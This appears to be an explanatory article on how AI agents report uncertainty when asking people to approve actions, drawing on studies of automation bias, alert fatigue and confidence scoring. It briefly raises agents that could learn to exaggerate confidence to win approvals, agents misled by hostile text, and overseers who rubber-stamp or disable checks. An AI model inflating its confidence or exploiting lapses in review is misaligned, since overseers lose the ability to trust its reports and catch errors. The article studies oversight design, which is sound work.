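# How AI agents should signal uncertainty when asking people to approve actions

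## What an approval request is for

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. The model chooses an action, runs it through a tool such as a command line, a browser or a payment service, and uses the result to choose the next one. An agent's errors take effect directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists silent deletion of files, unauthorised payments and leaks of private data among the risks. Developers therefore commonly build agents to send a person an approval request, a message that proposes an action, and to wait for permission before taking certain actions. The person who must approve or refuse, called the overseer, is often the same person who gave the agent the task and wants it finished.

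### Where agents stop

Many coding agents ask for approval before running individual commands. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run large computations. In its middle setting, which is typical, the agent can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project folders, but needs approval before it changes anything elsewhere or submits a computation. The agent must always ask before writing to the rest of the user's home directory, because it could otherwise alter the file that holds its own permissions. The platform also has a stricter setting, in which the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them, and a looser one that requires no confirmation.

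Other systems ask for approval of a larger unit, such as a whole plan, or only for particular kinds of action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reserves renewed approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments. The request must always come before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control over it.

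All of these are fixed approval rules. Somebody decides in advance which kinds of action need permission, and the agent stops at every one of them, doubtful or not. An escalation is different: the agent itself hands a decision to a person because something about this particular case warrants it. Many systems use both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines them in one formula, under which the agent turns to a person if

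p < τ, or the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or its cost exceeds a set budget,

where p is the estimated probability of success and τ (tau) is a confidence threshold. Only the condition p < τ depends on an estimate of the agent's own reliability. The other two would stop a perfectly confident agent as well.

Security is one reason to keep the fixed part. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises customers to sort actions by risk with deterministic code, because hostile text in the material an agent reads could lead a language model to class a dangerous request as harmless. Its baseline lets agents read without asking, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and external communications. Because no list covers everything, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds review requests that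 arise while the agent runs, for instance when an instruction turns out to be ambiguous and a wrong guess would waste a lot of work.

If a rule sends every deletion for approval, the overseer can't infer anything about a particular deletion from receiving a request. If the agent chooses which actions to escalate, a request is a sign of doubt, and the absence of one looks like a sign that all is well. Treating that absence as reassurance is risky because it invites automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself.

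### A request to delete 4,120 records

Suppose an agent is preparing to move a company's customer database to a new system. It has found 4,120 records that it judges to be duplicates, and it asks to delete them. The newest backup it can see is nine days old. If the deletion is wrong, staff will spend 40 hours repairing the damage. A careful review of the request takes half an hour.

The request could be wrong in several ways. Some of the pairs might be a father and son with the same name at the same address. Some customers might have changed their details in the past nine days, so restoring a backup would bring back old data. There may also be a backup from last night that the agent can't access, which would make a mistake much less serious. In half an hour, an overseer could open thirty of the pairs and ask the database administrator about backups. Since a wrong deletion costs eighty times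 as much as a review, a review that always found the error would be worthwhile if more than one such request in eighty were wrong.

The overseer, though, has only a message and perhaps a long log, while the agent has its trajectory, the full sequence of its steps and the results it observed, including how it matched the records. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when a request shows only the proposed action, without the reasoning, the data sources or the possible consequences. Much of the overseer's information therefore comes from what the agent writes about its own uncertainty. This may take the form of a confidence report, a statement in numbers or words of how likely the agent is to be right.

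### When an approval is a check

A click on "approve" does not prove that anyone checked the action. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself make the outcome better. An approval is meaningful if the person would probably have refused had the action been wrong. Rubber-stamping is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal. For example, an overseer who approves the deletion after reading "duplicates found" would also have approved it if half of the pairs were different people.

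A single approval doesn't show whether the overseer would have refused a wrong or harmful action. Over many requests, though, it is possible to measure the catch rate, which is the share of such actions that the overseer refuses. In the human-in-the-loop condition of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them, so the catch rate was about 60%. Outside experiments, the catch rate is harder to measure because nobody has marked which actions are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and counting how many the overseer finds.

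The catch rate is inadequate on its own because an overseer who refuses everything catches every error. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents respect people's approvals and rejections, illustrates this with two mechanical baselines. A policy of never acting prevented all 100 forbidden effects but completed none of the 100 approved tasks. A policy of always acting completed all 100 tasks but produced all 100 forbidden effects. The catch rate therefore needs to be read alongside the wrongful refusal rate, the share of sound proposed actions that the overseer refuses. That rate is equally uninformative alone, since it is zero for an overseer who approves everything.

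Take 200 requests, of which ten are wrong, and four invented overseers:

| Overseer | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate | Errors carried out | Sound actions blocked | Share of approved actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 5% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 190 | no approvals |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 5 | 95 | 5% |
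| Examines each request | 90% | 10% | 1 | 19 | 0.6% |

The random overseer stops five errors, but the actions that overseer approves are exactly as likely to be wrong as unreviewed ones. Approval is evidence that an action is sound only if the catch rate exceeds the wrongful refusal rate. It is therefore not enough for the counterfactual test that the overseer would probably have refused a wrong action, because someone who refuses 80% of requests at random would probably have refused a sound one too.

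Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the theory psychologists use for judgements from noisy evidence. The theory separates how well a person can tell two states apart from how readily the person gives one of the answers. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the catch rate, F is the wrongful refusal rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An overseer who refuses everybody's requests a little more often raises both H and F and may leave d′ where it was. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models in the overseer's role, explains its measures with a catch rate of 99% beside a wrongful refusal rate of 58%. The first figure looks superb. Together they give a d′ of about 2.1, and an overseer who catches 85% of errors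 and wrongly refuses 15% of sound actions has the same d′. The two separate good from bad equally well, and one of them is far more suspicious.

Which overseer is preferable depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. Suppose that all 200 requests resemble the database deletion, and that each wrongful refusal causes an hour of delay. The suspicious overseer then loses about 4 hours to missed errors and 110 to needless refusals, while the other loses about 60 and 28.5, so the suspicious overseer loses more time overall. If a wrongful refusal causes only half an hour of delay, the suspicious overseer loses less. A test that scores only caught errors would ignore the time lost to needless refusals and so reward suspicion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same argument about tests of people who check AI-assisted work.

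### Calibration and discrimination

People easily confuse two properties of confidence reports, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated agent assigns a 90% chance of being right to each of a set of actions, nine in ten of them turn out to be right. Discrimination is how well the reports separate right actions from wrong ones.

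Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence on each of 200 requests, and 190 of them are right. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help an overseer find the ten errors, because every request has the same reported confidence. An overseer with time to examine 50 requests might as well pick them at random, and would come across two or three of the errors on average.

Suppose the agent instead reports 98% confidence on 150 of the requests, three of which are wrong, and 86% on the other 50, seven of which are wrong. It is still perfectly calibrated and still makes ten errors, but an overseer who spends the same 25 hours examining the 50 doubtful requests now reviews seven of those errors.

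Discrimination can also exist without calibration. An agent that reported 80% on every right action and 70% on every wrong one would be badly underconfident about the right ones, and neither number would match how often its actions were right. But an overseer who noticed the pattern could find every error. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right action has a higher confidence report than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, for the agent that always reports 95%, about 0.74 for the agent with two levels of confidence, and 1 for the underconfident agent.

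Values below 0.5 are also possible. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave agents fabricated evidence about unknowable matters, and the agents tended to state lower probabilities for the events they got right than for the ones they got wrong. An overseer who concentrated on the least confident reports would have been checking the ones more likely to be right.

Calibration is useful even without discrimination. If deletions like the one in the database example go wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss is two hours per request, so half an hour of review is worthwhile. But this applies equally to every request, so the overseer learns how much checking the requests deserve overall but not which ones to focus on, which is harder to decide when there are many requests and little time.

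### What the law asks of the overseer

European law already contains some of these ideas in less exact form. The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee a system the Act classes as high-risk while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically, which the article calls automation bias. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* interprets these requirements to mean that a single consent screen before work starts is not enough, because the overseer must be able to intervene later.

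These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that tidies a customer database would probably belong to neither group. Article 14 also sets no catch rate or other measure of whether oversight works. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even a reviewer who knows about automation bias may have only four seconds for each request.

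Data-protection law comes closer to the counterfactual test. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that United Kingdom rules in force since 5 February 2026 require safeguards for solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that the person needs real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In its case study, software marks job candidates red, amber or green, and a hiring manager reads the green applications properly but rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate.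 The manager would also have rejected a candidate whom the software had wrongly marked red, so the manager's catch rate for those errors is close to zero, whatever it may be for the green applications.

### Five views of what the agent should say

None of these laws settles what an agent should write about its uncertainty, and there are at least five proposals. The first is to include a probability in every request, so the overseer of the database migration would see "94% likely to be correct" beside the 4,120 records. The second is for the agent to act alone when its confidence is high and ask only when it falls below a threshold, on the theory that rare requests get more attention. The third is for the agent to state what it does not know instead of relying on a single number. Here it would say that it has found no backup from the past nine days and has not confirmed that the matching records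 belong to the same people. The fourth, from some researchers, is for the overseer to record a judgement on the deletion before seeing the agent's. The fifth is for a separate automated reviewer to clear the routine requests, which are most of them, and leave the overseer the few that need a person.

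## What repeated approval does to people

All five proposals change what an overseer reads, or how often, so they depend on the overseer still reading when a dangerous request arrives. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published an experiment that directly tested whether overseers keep reading.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

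Only 143 of them refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands. At the testers' average catch rate, an overseer would stop one or two of the ten errors among the 200 requests in the earlier example.

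Real users might do better than the testers, whose own projects were not at stake. Someone who clicks through prompts in a test might well stop before a command that would wipe their employer's database. Real users might also do worse, since people who know they are being evaluated probably take more care than usual. Anthropic was also studying its own product, in an article announcing a change that a low human score helps to justify. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, readily accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is unsafe. His doubts concern Anthropic's separate claims about hostile instructions, which he would like to see independently confirmed.

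The fall from 17% to 5% should also be interpreted cautiously. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures come from different people at different points in a session. Unless the prompt's timing was random, testers who had already answered 50 other prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

The 13.6% figure does not apply to human reviewers in every setting. In the experiment on user-authored permission policies, participants refused about 60% of the overreaching actions that prompts showed them. But their task was to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, whereas the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were coding.

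### Refusing prompts and refusing plans

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show that they are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If exactly 3% of prompts deserved refusal, a perfect overseer would also approve 97%. The experiment is informative because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

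However, it does not give the testers' wrongful refusal rate. If they refused harmless prompts as often as ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds, their d′ would be about 0.8, far below the 2.1 of the two overseers compared earlier. The estimate is rough because it combines data from two different groups of people.

Users refuse far more often when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which may be true, but people also have many ordinary reasons to reject a plan. It might leave out a requirement, do more than the user wanted, or rely on a software library that the team avoids, and rejecting it is a normal way to get a better one. People rarely have such reasons to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

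Suppose 39 of 100 plans miss something the user asked for, and two of the other 61 contain a step that would destroy data. A user who rejects only the 39 has a refusal rate of 39% but catches neither destructive step. Someone would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic did with commands, to find out whether people review plans better than commands.

Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts, which reduces the catch rate on the skipped requests to zero. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, often broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

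### Trusting the machine over the gauges

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before coding agents existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes a classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when something happened. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do.

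The aid was right about most of the 100 events, but it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

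The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The students even underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to keep in mind that machines make mistakes, but knowing this was evidently not enough to make the students check the gauges.

Skitka calls the two kinds of mistake omission errors and commission errors. In approval, an overseer makes an omission error by assuming that all is well because the agent did not ask, and a commission error by approving a bad action because the agent proposed it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error. Correct software alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, but incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than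 people who had no alerts to rely on.

People can still do better with an automated aid than without one. The students in Skitka's study responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it, because the aid was usually right. Automation bias does more harm than good when the harm from the few failures far outweighs the benefit of the many successes, and developers add approval requests mainly for actions where this is true.

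*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a research review, concludes that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Developers are in this situation when an agent asks them about one part of a program while they are writing another.

If people don't check because checking takes attention away from something else, one remedy is to make checking easier. Skitka's students had gauges to check, but the overseer of a coding agent may have much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents had damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would allow it. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt was among the causes. Prompts typically show the command but not its effects on files. A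 request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in that script. The paper reproduces a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent Codex that shows several lines of shell code for replacing one word in one file.

Zhong and colleagues propose having the agent work on a staged copy of the files, so that the user can review the actual changes before they become permanent. Their system still asks the user before an agent reads a protected file, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed less user interaction than the usual arrangement and had the same success rate, 99%.

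Better information would not have helped everyone in those reports. In 80 of the 290, the user had approved actions automatically, for instance by turning on a setting known as "YOLO mode" that lets the agent do anything without asking. Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. People post reports like these when something has gone wrong, so the counts can't show how often automatic approval ends badly.

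### Too many requests, and the same one again

Hospitals have dealt with the same problem, called alert fatigue, for decades. Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and clinicians can override the warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides are justified, just as most approvals of an agent's commands are.

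Ancker and colleagues distinguish two explanations that are both called "fatigue". The first is overload, in which a clinician gets more alerts than they have time to sort into useful and useless. The second is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to a particular alert the longer they live with it. Sending fewer uninformative alerts would address overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look would address desensitisation.

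To test the two, they examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians, covering more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and over 300,000 drug alerts. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so the alerts, rather than the amount of work, seem to have worn people down.

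These are associations between clinicians' averages, so they don't prove that cutting reminders would raise acceptance. If the relationship were causal, three additional reminders per visit would reduce the likelihood of acceptance to about a third of its original level (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

The evidence for desensitisation was weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. In an earlier study they cite, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to settle this, and people may well tire of some alerts and not others.

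Patient monitors show how many alarms hospital staff can face. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded all 2,558,760 alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Trained nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that had signaled irregular heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. The study did not measure how many real emergencies staff missed, but it describes a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing.

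Fatigue from one type of alert may also reduce responses to other types, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review. If the same is true of agents' requests, many trivial requests for file access could make people less attentive to a request about a payment.

Habituation is security researchers' term for the gradual loss of attention to a repeated warning, such as a browser warning or permission dialogue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers who use coding agents. One said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all alike, and after a while "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of being faster.

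In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. The respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media.

More than three quarters said that they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain special privileges. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, unless developers are much more careful on their own machines. People may look harder at a request once they notice that it is dangerous, but they won't notice if they have stopped reading the prompts.

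Salerno and colleagues also conclude that a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a settled preference. Software that learns a user's preferences from past decisions could therefore turn a lapse of attention into a permanent rule.

### When almost every request is sound

Even if an overseer received only a few requests, all informative and no two alike, they would probably still miss some of the bad ones if nearly all the requests were sound. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In the first laboratory demonstration, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets that were present half of the time and 30% of those present 1% of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

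Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

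Their false-alarm rate moved the other way, from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. This would be expected if people demand more evidence before reporting a cancer when cancers are rare. In signal-detection terms, their criterion shifts while their sensitivity (d′) stays the same. The rates in Evans and colleagues don't fit this perfectly, since they give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers.

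*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in reluctance, so the true increase may be smaller than the average.

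For an overseer, such a shift would lower both the catch rate and the wrongful refusal rate. It need not be laziness. In the database deletion example, a half-hour review is worthwhile only if more than one request in eighty is wrong, and someone who has approved hundreds of sound requests could reasonably conclude that the real rate is lower. But someone who stops reviewing requests for this reason will also skip the review when a request is wrong.

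Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there had been nothing to find. Coding agents may unintentionally give similar feedback, because each approved command usually runs without trouble and the overseer learns again that approving was fine.

Misses may instead come from wandering attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help as much as a greater willingness to refuse.

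The effect has resisted many attempts to remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at and making them wait before answering. A countdown on the "approve" button may therefore not help, but a wait after the answer might. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses are hasty responses, which people catch if they can correct themselves. An agent could pause briefly between approval and execution so that the overseer can cancel.

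Making targets less rare has worked more reliably. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues got a similar improvement without the extra false alarms by scattering known targets through the task, but this mostly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones.

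### Fewer requests or better odds

Asking less often would relieve overload, but errors might still be just as rare among the remaining requests. The earlier example illustrates the difference. In it, an agent makes 200 requests, ten of them wrong, and reports 98% confidence on 150 and 86% on the other 50.

| Change | Requests the overseer sees | Wrong ones among them | Share wrong | Errors that nobody reviews |
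|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0 |
| Vary the wording and layout | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0 |
| Show the effects of each action | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0 |
| Drop half at random | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| Drop the 150 confident ones | 50 | 7 | 14% | 3 |
| Add ten planted errors | 210 | 20 | 9.5% | 0 |

Varying the requests addresses habituation but leaves the overseer with just as many to read. Showing an action's effects makes it easier to check the action independently, if the overseer reads them. Dropping half the requests at random halves the load, but errors are just as rare among the remaining requests, and five errors now go through unseen. Planting errors makes bad requests more common but adds ten requests to the overseer's load.

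Dropping the confident requests gives people fewer requests to review and makes each remaining one more likely to be a real error. It also creates the conditions for an omission error, because three wrong actions now go ahead without anyone being asked. If the confidence reports were no better than chance at separating right actions from wrong ones, dropping 150 requests would let seven or eight errors through, and the remaining requests would be no more likely to be wrong than before.

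The change that would have helped Anthropic's testers most depends on why their catch rate fell from 17% to 5%. They may have become reluctant to refuse anything. With a constant d′ of 0.8, the catch rate would fall that much if they went from refusing about 4% of harmless prompts to about 0.7%. In that case, the low-prevalence research is the better guide, and the testers needed a higher share of requests that deserved refusal. But if they kept refusing 4% of harmless prompts, their d′ fell to about 0.1, which means they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. They had most likely stopped reading, and fewer or more varied prompts would be the more promising remedy. Comparing how many harmless prompts they refused early and late in their sessions would show which happened.

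## The case for a probability on every request

An overseer who doesn't have time to examine every request properly has to choose which ones to examine. Those who want a probability on every request think the agent should help with that choice. If overseers could trust the probabilities, they could use them to decide where to spend their time.

### What a trustworthy number would do

In the database example, a wrong deletion takes 40 hours to repair and a review takes half an hour. If the agent reports a 94% chance that the deletion is right, approving it unread has an expected loss of 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 hours, so a review that would find the error is worthwhile. At 99%, the expected loss is 0.4 hours, which is less than the review would take, so the overseer would do better to approve the deletion unread.

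Suppose another request, to rename a folder, has an 80% chance of being right and would take an hour to undo if wrong. Its expected loss is 0.2 hours, which is less than the deletion's even if the deletion is 99% likely to be right. If the agent only flagged its most doubtful requests, the overseer would check the folder rename. With a probability on every request, the overseer can multiply the chance of error by the stakes and check the deletion instead.

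A number might also counter the low-prevalence effect, because "70%" at the top of a message gives the overseer a reason to look closely even after hundreds of sound requests. And if every request has a number, the overseer doesn't have to guess what a missing warning means.

This argument predates AI agents. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes a 1995 proposal by Woods for alarms that indicate their degree of certainty. People busy with another task could then judge whether an alarm is worth the interruption before turning to it.

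### Amazon's advice and its exception

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice to companies that build agents. Its *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* lists a missing confidence score as a common mistake, because reviewers can't tell a confident recommendation from a speculative one. Showing a score without explaining its meaning and limits is also a mistake, because reviewers then trust high scores too much. AWS recommends a plain-language explanation beside each score, a list of similar past decisions, and a flag when a score is far from the average for that type of operation.

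However, AWS makes an exception that covers many approval requests. It considers the agent's confidence useful when a reviewer is judging whether a recommendation is correct, but less useful when the reviewer is deciding whether to allow a risky action, because the agent would not have proposed an action it thought was wrong. For risky actions, AWS prefers signals from independent systems, such as anomaly detection and policy checks.

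The database deletion fits both descriptions because it is risky and requires the overseer to judge whether the records are duplicates. AWS's reasoning seems too strong here, since an agent might propose the deletion at 60% confidence or at 99%, with expected losses of 16 hours and 0.4 hours respectively. The exception makes more sense when hostile text has deceived the agent, which could then be 99% confident in a harmful action.

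For the first kind of review, AWS suggests a "grounding score", which measures how well the agent's source material supports its response. That is not quite a probability of being right, either. The deletion could get a high score because the database does contain 4,120 matching names and addresses, and still remove a father or son who shares the other's name and address.

### Four events behind one percentage

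"94% likely to be correct" could mean at least four things: that this step is correct, that the whole task will succeed, that the user would endorse the action, or that the action will not cause harm.

Researchers often choose the second. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent attaches a confidence report to every action, but the report is meant to estimate

c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t),

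where h_t is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, and Y is 1 if it eventually solves the task. The paper prefers this to the probability that the current step is correct because a long task has many valid routes, which makes a "correct" step hard to define. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also defines an agent's confidence as its chance of succeeding at the whole task.

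Definitions of success also vary. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which studies customer-service agents, counts skipped confirmations and unrequested actions as failures, which brings its definition of success closer to what the user would endorse. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that an agent's confidence can also concern its interpretation of the instructions or its plan.

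With invented but plausible numbers, the four probabilities for the deletion could be far apart:

| Event | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every deleted record duplicates one that stays | 94% | Some matches may be relatives at one address |
| The migration succeeds | 80% | The new system may reject old date formats |
| The user would endorse the deletion | 60% | The user asked for a migration and may want the duplicates archived |
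| The deletion causes 40 hours of repair work | 3% | There is a 6% chance of error and an even chance that last night's backup exists |

An overseer who takes "94%" to mean "you would agree with this" will be badly misled, because the chance of that is 60%. The probability of task success is no substitute. It is lower than 94% for reasons unrelated to the duplicates, and the migration could also pass all its tests after the agent has deleted the record of somebody's father. If the agent reports the probability of harm instead, a higher number is worse.

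Even the first event is ambiguous. If 94% of the records are duplicates, the agent is about to delete about 247 records that it should keep. If there is a 94% chance that all 4,120 are duplicates, it will probably delete none that it should keep. If errors were independent, the second reading would require each match to be about 99.9985% certain. But the errors may share a cause, such as a matching rule that ignores dates of birth, so this reading is more plausible than it looks.

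A confidence score can be the probability of failure. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* includes a prompt that has a model guess whether an agent succeeded and give the probability that the guess is right. If the model answers "No" with 90% confidence, the chance of success is 10%, and a screen that showed only the 90% would make a likely failure look like a likely success.

Splitting the number up can make it more informative. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method that breaks the claim "the agent accomplished its task" into smaller claims, estimates confidence in each from evidence in the trajectory, and combines the results. For the deletion, the smaller claims might be that the names and addresses match, that matching records belong to the same person, and that nobody needs the extra copies. An overseer who could see the confidence in each claim could check the least certain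 one first.

### Scoring the reports

Once the event is clearly defined, a scoring rule can score each reported probability against what happened. The rule is proper if an agent gets its best average score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse average.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is strictly proper. For a reported probability q it is

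(q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an agent believes that an action has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports q, it expects a score of (1 − q)² with probability 0.7 and q² with probability 0.3. The average is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The first term on the right is zero only when q is 0.7, so the agent gets its lowest expected score, 0.21, by reporting 70%. Reporting either 50% or 90% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30.

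Some reasonable-looking rules reward an agent for misstating its belief. If the score were the plain distance between q and y, an agent that believed 70% would expect an average score of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the agent would do best by claiming certainty.

The Brier score has a weakness for approval requests, which is that it barely penalizes exaggeration near certainty. An agent that believes a probability is 95% but reports 99% worsens its expected score by only 0.04² = 0.0016. For the deletion, that exaggeration leads the overseer to skip a half-hour review when the expected loss is two hours. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, penalizes confident errors more heavily. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and it has no upper limit.

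Second, an agent can have a good average score even if its reports don't help an overseer choose what to review. Of the two calibrated agents described earlier, the one that always reports 95% has an average Brier score of 0.0475, and the one with two levels of confidence has an average of 0.0448. These scores are nearly the same, but only the second agent's reports help an overseer find the errors.

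A proper scoring rule also favours honesty only if the agent is optimising the score alone. If training also rewards approvals, the agent could still learn to exaggerate.

### What graded alarms did for people

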